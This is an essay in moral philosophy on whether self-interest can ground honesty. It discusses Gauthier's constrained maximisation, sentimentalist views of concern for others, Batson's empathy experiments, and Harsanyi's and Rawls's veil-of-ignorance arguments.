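Two constrained maximisers may be unable to decide whether to cooperate. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but knowing this about each other doesn't tell them what to expect. Mintoff compares them to two people each waiting for the other to move first. Defining a constrained maximiser as somebody who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. Mintoff discusses Richmond Campbell's proposal to solve this by having each look for a separate feature in her partner, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. If both have that feature and look for it, they can cooperate.

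### The convincing mimic

An egoist may accept all this and decide to pretend to be a cooperator. If half the people he meets are constrained maximisers and none of them can detect the pretence, he gets 1 from each of them and 1/3 from everyone else, an average of 0.67. A genuine constrained maximiser who never misjudges anyone averages only 0.5.

Gauthier allows that pretence can sometimes be the best policy, but replies that nobody has shown, or could show, that it always is. If others are too good at detecting it, or keeping it up is too great a strain, the best way to get the benefits of honesty is to be honest. He adds that someone who becomes honest in this way may be unable to give it up later. Constrained maximisers can also become better at spotting mimics, which lowers q.

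This is a reasonable account of most people's situation. Someone who blushes when he lies and later forgets what he said is probably better off honest, and would be wise to raise his children to be honest too. But the reply is weakest for the clever sociopath philosophers imagine, who lies without strain and is very hard to catch. On Gauthier's own terms, such a person may have no reason to become honest.

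There are also more than two dispositions to choose from, as critics whom Mintoff cites have pointed out. An agent could cooperate with anybody who would otherwise retaliate and cheat anybody who would cooperate regardless. It would do as well as a constrained maximiser among equals, and better among trusting people. Mintoff still believes that some disposition other than maximising utility act by act will be rational in realistic conditions, but he doesn't think it will be Gauthier's. If the best disposition is the one that exploits trusting people, careful prudence leads to something much worse than morality.

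### A rational disposition and an irrational act

Even if the mimic fails and genuine honesty is the best disposition to have, it may not be rational to act honestly in the alley. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier argues that agents do better if they accept the theory of constrained maximisation, and that this makes it the correct theory of rational conduct. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), denied that the second claim follows from the first.

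Parfit used an example based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family anyway, to get rid of the witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. He now says that he loves his children and invites the robber to kill them. Threats have no effect on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, it could be rational to turn oneself into a person who returns wallets even if returning a particular wallet is irrational.

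Gauthier would answer that a person who judges each act separately is a straightforward maximiser, and that others will treat her as one if they can tell how she chooses. In his view, a way of choosing is hardly rational if the people who follow it get less of what they want than people who choose differently.

This answer runs into trouble when we ask whether the constrained maximiser can change her mind. Suppose her partner has already kept his side of the bargain and she can still drop her disposition. She has now gained everything she could by being trustworthy, so it is prudent for her to drop it and cheat. If she can't drop it, she will keep the bargain, but she then resembles the man who took the drug, and her keeping it doesn't show that keeping it is rational. Gauthier later gave up the idea that rational people maximise under a constraint. By 2013 he held that in such situations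 they aim from the start at an outcome that is best for all of them together. That view leaves no constraint for her to drop once her partner has acted, but an egoist will want to know why he should aim at such an outcome.

The Canadian contractarian philosopher Jan Narveson can largely avoid this dispute because he starts with a different question. He sees morality as a set of rules meant to regulate everybody's conduct, and asks which rules it is rational for people to propose to one another and reinforce. Each person gains if others are honest, so each has a reason to praise honesty, blame cheating and bring children up accordingly. Narveson allows that the rule it is rational to reinforce may not always be the one it is rational for an individual to follow, but he thinks that with enough reinforcement the two will usually coincide. This modest claim is plausible. A knave could still sometimes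 gain by breaking the rules, but everyone else would have a reason to make those occasions rare.

### People outside the bargain

Contractarian rules protect people because others gain by cooperating with them or lose by making enemies of them. Some people can neither benefit nor threaten others. Suppose the wallet belongs to a man who is dying alone in hospital, has no family and will never find out who took it. He can't return a favour or warn anyone about the thief. Severely disabled people, future generations and animals may be in the same position towards everyone. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit does not extend to animals, the unborn or people born with severe disabilities.

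Contractarians have several replies. Narveson points out that anyone may become disabled, so a prudent person has reason to support rules that would protect her if she did. Parents care about their children regardless of what the children can contribute, so they will insist on protection for them as a condition of cooperating with others. Most people also dislike cruelty, and a contractarian agent may act on that dislike as on any other preference.

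These replies extend the protection a long way, but they make it depend on the wrong thing. The dying man is safe only if he has a devoted sister or the finder happens to be soft-hearted. Otherwise, the finder who takes his money breaks no rule of the bargain, although most people would think the theft worse because the man is helpless. The insurance argument has a similar gap, since a person can be certain that he will never belong to another race or be born with a disability. John Rawls and John Harsanyi rule out this knowledge by having people choose the rules without knowing who they are. Gauthier refuses to do this because he wants an agreement that people have reason to accept when they know exactly what their talents and interests are.

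A contractarian can also say that the bargain covers only part of morality, perhaps justice, and that kindness covers the rest. This is a sensible position, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that prudence is enough.

### Whether this agent is still merely prudent

Unlike the wallet-finder, who follows rules out of prudence, the constrained maximiser keeps her promises to people she expects to cooperate, even when nobody could catch her and she will never see them again. She would keep those promises even if she found Glaucon's ring. So the prediction in step 2 of the four-step argument, that the agent will break the rule once the sanction is gone, is false of her. Gauthier insists that although an egoist may have a selfish reason to become a cooperator, the choice is "the egoist's last act as an egoist".

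She still acquired her disposition for prudential reasons. If she had already owned the ring and could have used it to hide her character, she would have had no reason to acquire the disposition. She has something like respect for rules, but nothing said so far gives her any concern for the people she deals with. She could keep every promise and still fail Rosas's test for altruism, by losing interest in her partners' welfare once she had another way to secure her own.

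Gauthier saw that this character would be unattractive, and addresses the problem in the last chapters of *Morals by Agreement*. He distinguishes two kinds of people who might accept his argument. "Economic man" understands why he should accept moral limits but resents them and would be glad to be rid of them. Gauthier says such a man cannot be truly just. The "liberal individual" comes to value cooperation for itself, as an orchestra player enjoys making music that nobody could make alone, and grows attached to the people who cooperate on fair terms. She feels guilty if she cheats them. Gauthier thinks people need such feelings to be truly motivated by morality, but he wants them to check those feelings by reason first. For example, a wife whose affection leads her to accept a marriage that serves only her husband is being exploited through her feelings, and should question them.

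The feelings also help with a practical gap in the theory. *Morals by Convention* (Chiotis 2012) objects that Gauthier never explains how an agent internalises the disposition to cooperate. People can't make themselves trustworthy by deciding that it would benefit them. If they become trustworthy through affection, habit and upbringing, the gap is smaller. But then the calculation doesn't produce their honesty. It only shows people who already have such feelings that they won't lose by keeping them, and an agent who never had them, and who lies well, can conclude by the same reasoning that he doesn't need them.

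## Concern for others as the missing ingredient

David Hume and Adam Smith started from affection, whereas Gauthier added it at the end of his theory to support an honesty he had already justified by self-interest. Hume and Smith are the best-known sentimentalists, philosophers who hold that morality grows out of feelings such as sympathy and that reasoning alone would never move anyone to act well. In their view, the prudent rule-follower lacks concern for others, which means caring about other people's welfare for its own sake.

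Hume asks in his *Enquiry* whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. He thinks nobody would, so the stranger's pain must matter even to people who have nothing to gain from the stranger. The wallet-finder who responds only to sanctions would also avoid the toes, but only because the stranger might hit back.

Smith opens *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by claiming that other people's happiness is necessary even to a very selfish man, "though he derives nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it". He thinks we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and feel a weaker version of what we would feel there. Egoists can reply that the man wants others to be happy only for the sake of that pleasure. Hume's best answer to egoism is the example of a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the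 child dies. If she had only wanted to be comfortable, the death would have been a relief, because it freed her from the work of nursing.

Philosophers now usually put the question in terms of ultimate desires. A desire is ultimate if it doesn't depend on a belief that satisfying it will bring the person something else she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the contrasting example of a woman who wants to go to Main Street because she wants an espresso and believes the best one is there. Her desire to go is instrumental, and it disappears if she learns that the café has closed. Someone has concern for others if she has an ultimate desire for another person's well-being.

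### The gangster and his mother

Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972), asked how different an amoralist is from the rest of us. His amoralist ignores moral considerations but still has affections, like a gangster in a film who dotes on his mother. *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes on Williams, describes the gangster as looking after her because "she's sick" or "she needs me", not because she might otherwise cut him out of her will.

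Williams argues that this man can already treat somebody's need as a reason to help. He could consider other people's needs by applying the same kind of thought to them. Once he does, he is inside morality, though Williams says that he is "not very far into it".

The gangster is capricious, but he isn't necessarily making a logical mistake. He can truthfully say that he loves his mother and doesn't love you. Williams therefore thinks that the gangster needs more imagination and wider sympathies, and that an argument won't supply them. A psychopath who cares about nobody would have no sympathies to widen.

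On this account, the amoralist differs from a decent person in degree, though the difference may still be enormous. Love for his mother may even make the gangster more dangerous to anyone who annoys her. Williams also says that sympathy may not be the only way into morality, so Kant's second shopkeeper, who gives the right change without caring about his customers, could still be moral.

### A weight on the other person's loss

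The simplest way to add concern to the wallet-finder's calculation is to give the owner's loss a weight. Suppose that nobody can ever find out who took the wallet. As before, keeping it is worth g = 100 to the finder and costs the owner L = 150. A finder who gives her loss a weight of a values keeping the wallet at

g − aL = 100 − 150a

He returns it once a is above 2/3. At a = 0 he is the prudent agent again, at a = 1 her loss matters to him exactly as much as his own would, and below zero he enjoys it. (This puts both people's utilities on one scale, which takes further assumptions.)

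A smaller weight is enough if there is some risk of discovery. In the alley, where the chance of discovery is 0.1, keeping the wallet is still worth 60 to the finder after expected sanctions. The owner gets her wallet back if someone catches the finder, so her expected loss is 0.9 × 150 = 135, ignoring the trouble she has in the meantime. The finder returns the wallet if 135a exceeds 60, so the weight a must be above about 0.44.

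The inner cost c was the same whoever owned the wallet. Concern varies with the owner:

| Whose 100 it is, with no risk of discovery | Owner's loss | The finder returns it if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A rich man who would hardly notice | 20 | 5 |
| The ordinary owner | 150 | 0.67 |
| A pensioner carrying her rent | 400 | 0.25 |

A finder who cares about the rich man exactly as much as himself still keeps the rich man's money, so an agent could care a lot about others and steal regularly.

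Williams's gangster gives his mother a high weight and everyone else zero. In this model, widening his sympathies means giving more people a positive weight. But a positive weight is not enough to show concern. Rosas's landlord also behaves as if he gave weight to his tenant's health, until he insures the rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some economists and anthropologists would still call his preference altruistic, because their definition doesn't depend on why he has it. The sentimentalist, like Rosas, also considers his motive.

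How an agent came to give weight to others' interests may matter less. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want other children to have enough, and keep wanting it when no one praises her. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism, since she acquired the desire through rewards to herself, but they still count it as altruism. That seems right, because her desire is now about the other children.

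### The soup

A host is making soup for a vegetarian. Using the meat stock he already has would save him some trouble. She could not taste the difference, would never find out, and would not get ill. Most people think he would wrong her by serving it. But if concern for her means giving weight to her loss, it's hard to see what loss there is to weigh, since she would not react or feel any worse.

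Serving the meat stock saves the host trouble, which we can value at 10. If all he cares about in his guest's case is her welfare, understood as how her life feels to her, then a meal she never finds out about does her no harm. Serving it is worth 10 − a × 0 to him, where a is the weight he gives her welfare. That equals 10 for any a, so even a host who loved her as himself would serve it. He would also hide the packet, because she would be upset if she saw it. His concern restrains him only where she might find out, much as fear of sanctions restrains the wallet-finder.

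The host needs to care about the guest's values, which means giving weight to what she cares about even when it doesn't affect her welfare or reactions. We can include this by replacing her loss of welfare with the fall in her utility, which can depend on things she will never learn. For example, she might pay extra to eat at a restaurant with a separate vegetarian kitchen, even though she couldn't tell the difference from the food. Suppose her utility is 60 lower if she eats meat without knowing it. Serving it is now worth 10 − 60a to the host, so he makes a vegetable stock once a exceeds 1/6.

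Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes worse whenever her desires are frustrated, whether or not she knows it. On this view, the soup harms the guest, and the host needs only a better idea of welfare. But part of what she wants may be that animals do not die for food, which is hard to count as part of her own welfare. If the host gives weight to both her welfare and her utility, he should adjust the weights. Her utility already reflects her concern for her own welfare, so he would otherwise count that welfare twice.

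Weighing another person's utility creates a loop if she also weighs his. Let x₁ and x₂ be what each of two friends gets for himself, and a and b the weights they give each other:

U₁ = x₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = x₂ + bU₁

Substituting the second into the first gives

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 − ab)

With both weights at 0.5, a gift of 10 to the first friend is worth about 13.3 to him, because he is also glad that his friend is glad. He still gives his friend's share half the weight of his own, so the loop doesn't change what he chooses. If both weights are 1, each friend wants whatever the other wants, and the formula has no answer because its denominator is zero.

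Other people's values can also be nasty. Suppose one guest would gain 40 units of utility from seeing another humiliated, and the victim would lose 30. A host who gives both utilities the same weight should humiliate the victim. Going back to welfare doesn't solve this, since the first guest's enjoyment is part of his welfare. The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

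This restriction is sensible, but the host needs a standard for applying it. Wanting to see a swindler in prison may come from malice or from a sense of justice, and the host can't tell which from the strength of his concern.

A host needs more care when a guest's preference may rest on a mistake. Suppose the guest refuses a pill because she wrongly believes that the capsule contains gelatine, which comes from animals. Harsanyi would give weight to what she would prefer if she knew the facts and reasoned carefully, so the host should tell her what the capsule is made of. But a host who thinks vegetarianism itself is silly could use the same idea to justify serving her anything, on the ground that she would agree with him if she thought harder. It is safer to correct her facts openly and let her decide. The host with the meat stock can't claim to be doing that, because his plan works only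 if she doesn't know about the stock.

### Batson's experiments

All this assumes that people sometimes care about others for their own sake. But perhaps people who feel for a victim help only to end their own discomfort. Abraham Lincoln reportedly stopped to rescue some piglets and then denied that he had been unselfish. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, he said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them.

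The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing how people are motivated by empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes as an other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defends the hypothesis that this emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person.

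His best-known test lets people end their discomfort by leaving instead of helping the victim. If they want only to stop feeling bad, they should help less when they have this option, but if they want the victim to stop suffering, leaving doesn't achieve that.

In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. To vary empathy, the experimenters showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very like her own or very different. These are the proportions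 who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

As egoism predicts, most students in the top row refused to help when they could walk away. Most in the bottom row helped whether or not they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person. But In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments using this design, with consistent results.

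When Batson's group told students that the shocks would be clearly painful, even those who reported a good deal of empathy tended to refuse if they could leave. This is consistent with people giving others' welfare a real but modest weight, which a large enough personal sacrifice can exceed.

Leaving the room may not end the discomfort. Someone who walked away from his own mother in distress would keep thinking about her, and a student might expect to keep thinking about Elaine. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. People who felt empathy helped more than those who felt less, even when they expected to forget her easily.

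Another experiment came close to Glaucon's ring. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could offer to spend time with her. For some, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would know if they refused. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those told to read objectively, whether or not anyone would know. However, when researchers later repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates, imagining her feelings had no clear effect on the help they offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out another weakness. Many people believe that God punishes those who turn away from someone in need, so they may fear punishment even when no other person would know they had refused.

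*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) describes an experiment that tested whether people help for Smith's pleasure of seeing others happy. Some participants knew that they would hear how the woman they helped was getting on, and others knew that they wouldn't. If people were helping in order to share her joy, those who would hear nothing should have had less reason to help. Neither this experiment nor two related ones produced the pattern this explanation predicts.

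In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected to this way of ruling out selfish motives one at a time, because showing that people in a given situation aren't avoiding guilt doesn't show that they aren't avoiding sadness. They also proposed a motive that Batson had not ruled out, a sense of "oneness" in which people see part of themselves in the other person. In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had just been evicted, and said how much help they would give. To measure oneness, the researchers asked the students to choose the pair of overlapping circles that showed how close they felt to the person, and to rate how well the word "we" described the relationship. Once the researchers accounted for oneness, empathic concern no longer predicted helping in any of their three studies.

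It's not clear that this makes the help selfish. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. But someone who picks two overlapping circles doesn't believe that she and her evicted sister are one person. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that people merge their identities conceptually without confusing their bodies or circumstances. If "oneness" means that her sister's troubles matter to her almost as much as her own, it looks much like a high value of a.

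Batson's group repeated the work with a modified method and found that empathy did matter. Cialdini's group replied in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help, and that oneness explains costly help. A larger online study of 680 people in 2018 again found that empathy and helping go together, but this doesn't explain why they do.

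The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Batson has made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but has not proved that altruism exists. People might also help out of habit or to follow a principle or social norm, and his experiments weren't designed to exclude those motives. This gap matters less for the comparison with the prudent rule-follower than it does for Batson, because an agent that helps Elaine on principle, when it could safely leave, isn't merely prudent either.

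Young children provide some further evidence. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that toddlers of about 18 months will leave a new toy and cross the room, unprompted and unrewarded, to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped. The toddlers are probably too young to be managing their reputations, though their parents may have rewarded them for similar help before.

### A child on the waiting list

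Concern can also make people act unjustly. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson et al. (1995) told participants about a seriously ill child waiting for help from a charity and let them move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a better claim to it. About a third of those who had listened to her story objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined how she felt. In a companion experiment, participants assigned workers to tasks, and those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker. Even the participants who showed favouritism agreed that it was less fair and less moral.

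None of them needed to wish the other children any harm. Suppose that moving Sheri up benefits her by 50 and harms the children she overtakes by 60 in total. Anyone who weights all the children equally leaves the list alone. Someone who gives Sheri a weight of 1 and the others 0.5 compares 50 with 30 and moves her. The move is unfair and does more harm than good, even though all the weights are positive.

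The same thing happens on a larger scale when people care intensely about their own side. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* observes that moral beliefs can lead people to help some and be indifferent or even violent towards others, and gives terrorists as an example. But partiality isn't always a fault. A father who reads to his own daughter every night and not to the girl next door has done nothing wrong, though it would be unjust for him to favour his daughter when marking both girls' exams.

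A sentimentalist can reply that the solution is to widen people's concern. The title of Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) comes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. There is some evidence that strong feeling for others can also extend widely. Law et al. (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists tended to reason better and the organ donors to have more empathy, and reasoning and empathy each independently predicted more equitable and effective giving. These are correlations in unusual groups, so they don't show that making people more empathetic would make them fairer.

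Hume and Smith knew that sympathy is stronger for people who are close to us. Hume thought that we correct for this in our judgments by taking up a more general point of view, just as we allow for distance when we judge an object's size. Smith imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man makes some sad remarks and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributed this horror to reason and conscience, which make the man see himself as an impartial spectator would, as one person among many and no more important than the others. He didn't think benevolence explained it, because the man's benevolence was too weak to keep him awake for even an hour.

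## Self-interested choice when one does not know who one will be

Smith's humane European needs reason and conscience to see himself as one person among many. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed that self-interest could lead a person to the same view if he had to choose without knowing which person he is.

So far the wallet-finder has been uncertain only about other people's reactions. Suppose he is now sure that nobody will ever find out who took the wallet, but doesn't know whether he is the finder or the owner. As before, keeping it is worth 100 to the finder and costs the owner 150. If he has an even chance of being either, letting finders keep wallets has an expected utility of

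0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

and making them return wallets has an expected utility of 0. So he wants finders to return them, although he cares only about himself and has no sanction to fear. A finder who knew his own position would make the same choice if he gave the owner's loss as much weight as his own.

### Harsanyi's equal chance

Harsanyi first published this idea in 1953. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argues that each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They are seldom completely selfish, but they usually give more weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends than to strangers. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight. They guide a person's thinking only when he forces himself to take an impersonal attitude, which Harsanyi admits may happen very rarely.

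His example is a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. The preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgment. To make one, he must compare the two systems as if he had the same chance of occupying every position in each. He can still know that he is rich, as long as he does his best to disregard it.

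Harsanyi then applies decision theory:

1. A society has n positions, and the people who occupy them have utilities U₁, U₂, … Uₙ.
2. The chooser gives himself a probability of 1/n of occupying each position.
3. If he is rational, he picks the society with the highest expected utility, which is (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n.
4. This is the average utility of everybody in the society, so he ranks societies as a utilitarian would.

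The third step adds up different people's utilities, which requires some way of comparing them. Harsanyi compares them by imagining himself in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and values. For example, someone who hates fish should judge a fish-lover's dinner by the fish-lover's tastes. Harsanyi assumes that people react in much the same way once we have allowed for such differences. Nobody can test this assumption directly, but he points out that we rely on it whenever we believe that other people are conscious.

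The rich man's wallet is still a problem. He loses only 20, so letting the finder keep it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 for someone equally likely to be either of them. Harsanyi's chooser avoids this result by comparing general rules that everybody would know about, not single acts. If people could break a promise whenever breaking it was slightly better overall, nobody could make plans that relied on promises. Similarly, a rule that let finders keep rich people's money would leave each finder to decide who was rich.

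### Ten people and two arrangements

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". He called their situation the original position. *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service*, which applies his theory to Britain's health service, lists what these people don't know about themselves, including their race, gender, wealth, natural talents and religious and political convictions. The people choosing are rational and want to further their own interests.

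Rawls argued that they would first choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow social and economic inequalities only if these were attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and were to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He called this last condition the difference principle.

Rawls and Harsanyi can disagree even about a very simple choice. Suppose ten people must choose between two arrangements, and the numbers are utilities:

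| | One person gets | The other nine each get | Average | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | 100 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Arrangement B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Harsanyi's chooser takes A because its average is higher. A chooser who wants to guard against the worst place takes B, where the worst place is worth 18 instead of 10. This second rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

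Rawls favoured maximin because the people in the original position have no probabilities to work with. They don't know how many people in their society are rich or poor, and he denied that ignorance entitles them to treat every position as equally likely. Their choice will shape their whole lives and those of their descendants, so he thought they should not rest it on a guess. He also thought that if they could secure an acceptable minimum, they would have little reason to risk an intolerable life for the chance of a better one. Someone who can be sure of 18 would be rash to gamble on A if a life at 10 means slavery.

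Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose a third arrangement gives one person 17 and the other nine 1,000 each. Someone following maximin would still choose B, which gives each of the nine 982 less and the tenth only 1 more. Harsanyi thought Rawls had made a technical mistake about rational choice.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks this misdescribes the disagreement. On his account, Harsanyi's equal probabilities represent an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. This seems to explain the disagreement better than a simple mistake would. A person who chooses A behind the veil risks his own prospects, but when the veil lifts, nine people live at 10 and somebody else lives at 100. In their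 introduction, Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians take no more notice of individual people than a study of national petrol consumption takes of individual petrol tanks. If Moehler is right, self-interest cannot settle the choice between A and B, because that choice depends on which moral ideal the designer of the veil had in mind.

### Whether Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi's utilities come from the gambles people are willing to accept. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not established a connection between these utilities and well-being, so "average utility" may not mean average well-being. A comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* describes this as the main argument against his theorems.

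Suppose that the numbers in the table measure how well each person's life goes. The chooser is cautious, and the gambles she accepts show that her utility for a life is the square root of its welfare. Arrangement A then has an expected utility of (10 + 9 × 3.16)/10, or about 3.85, and B has one of about 4.24. She follows Harsanyi's procedure exactly and chooses B, even though average welfare is higher in A. "Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian" is the title of the economist John Roemer's chapter in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*.

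Harsanyi answers that people's gambles show how much the outcomes matter to them. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter at least a thousand times as much to him as losing the $5, perhaps because he needs the money for a deposit on a car. Harsanyi also imagines someone who risks his life escaping from a despotic government that has barred him from university. We can reasonably conclude that education is very important to him, and Harsanyi thinks society should give high priority to helping him get it.

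This is convincing about the refugee, but less so about a neighbour who wanted an education just as much but was too frightened to cross the border. Harsanyi's measure gives the neighbour's wish less weight because she is timid. The car buyer may also enjoy lotteries. Unless people's choices between gambles depend only on how much they value the outcomes, a self-interested person's choice behind the veil depends partly on her attitude to risk, and it is not obvious why that should affect what is fair.

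### Uncertainty about a real future

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock thought self-interested people could reach fair rules without pretending not to know who they were. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they considered people choosing a constitution, which will govern decisions for many years on questions nobody can yet foresee. A voter doesn't know whether she will be in the majority or the minority on those questions, so she has a selfish reason to want rules that are tolerable from either side. Later writers called this kind of ignorance a "veil of uncertainty".

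Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* applies the idea to voting rules. If a small group can decide for everybody, it may often make decisions that harm a given voter. If every decision requires unanimous consent, she can block harmful ones, but reaching agreement takes a lot of time and effort. A rational voter considers both the possible harm and the effort when she chooses the rule.

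The same reasoning applies to lost wallets. A young woman who expects to find about as many wallets as she loses over the next forty years will vote for a rule that finders must return them. Without the rule, one find and one loss together would leave her 50 worse off. Nobody has to persuade her to imagine that she doesn't know whether she will be the finder or the loser, because she really doesn't know.

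But some people know too much about their future for this to work. A street sweeper who expects to find three wallets for every one he loses would gain 300 and lose 150 under "finders keepers", so he votes against a rule that wallets must be returned. A slave-owner voting on slavery can be quite sure he will never be a slave. Real uncertainty therefore produces fair rules only where people's prospects are already similar or hard to predict.

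Having a selfish reason to choose a rule also doesn't give someone a selfish reason to keep it. Years after the vote, the young woman finds a wallet in the alley, and she now knows that she is the finder and not the owner. Her vote was prudent when she cast it, but that gives her no selfish reason to hand in the wallet now.

### What people choose behind a veil

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report 98 experiments that tested what real people would choose, using groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic version, students learned about four principles for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. They made practice choices for small sums and drew slips from a bag to learn their income class. Each group then discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. If the students agreed unanimously, their principle determined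 the range of possible payments, and chance determined which one each student got. If they didn't agree, the experimenters picked a set of payments at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 achieved it. The seven that failed were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended discussion after five minutes. Altogether 81 groups chose a principle:

- One group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible, which is Rawls's difference principle applied to income.
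- Ten groups chose to maximise average income.
- About three-quarters chose to maximise average income after guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

The minimum averaged about $10,000 to $11,500 of household income a year at the three North American universities, and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. If the numbers in the ten-person example were incomes, a minimum of 10 would still allow arrangement A, but a minimum of 15 would rule it out.

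These results count against Rawls's prediction more clearly than against Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's chooser maximises average utility, not average income, and a person who dreads destitution may gain more utility from a guaranteed minimum than from a slightly higher average income. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared a minimum to fire insurance. People pay to rule out a calamity, but they don't arrange their whole lives to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

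The students may not have been reasoning from self-interest alone, either. Some worried about ending up poor themselves, but one wanted to be rich without feeling that other people were hungry. That student brought concern for others into the discussion, so the group's choice doesn't show what purely selfish people would have done.

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether reasoning behind a veil of ignorance changes people's later judgments, in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, which gives a five-in-six chance of living if somebody pushes the man and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. They then judged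 the ordinary dilemma, as did a control group that had not done this exercise.

People who had gone through the veil exercise made more utilitarian choices. Huang and colleagues found the same effect in a medical dilemma, a question about policy for self-driving cars and a real decision about which of two charities should get a donation. Neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking another person's perspective could explain the effect. But participants were told they had an equal chance of being each person affected, as Harsanyi assumed, so the experiments don't show what people would choose if they weren't told the probabilities.

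Approving of the push is weak evidence of impartiality. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several did not hold more impartial views about helping others or making sacrifices themselves. The donation is better evidence because it involved real money and did not require anyone to approve of a killing.

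*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) dealt more directly with self-interest. It asked people how they would want scarce ventilators allocated during the COVID-19 pandemic if they didn't know whether they were young or old. In samples of 414 and 1,276, the question made people more willing to give priority to younger patients. Older participants, who otherwise opposed giving them priority, came to support it.

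It is less clear whether such choices last once people know their own position. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) had people choose principles for how an AI system should distribute its help. They found initial evidence that people who had chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their choice once they knew how it affected them and had a selfish reason to change it.

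### Why choose as if one did not know

The finder in the alley knows that he is the finder. He can agree, without any error in his arithmetic, that he would want wallets returned if he had an even chance of being the owner, and still keep this one because he has no such chance. The veil gives a selfish person a reason to be honest only if he sets aside what he knows about his position. The finder has no prudential reason to do that, since the knowledge is worth 100 to him. This is why Gauthier did without a veil.

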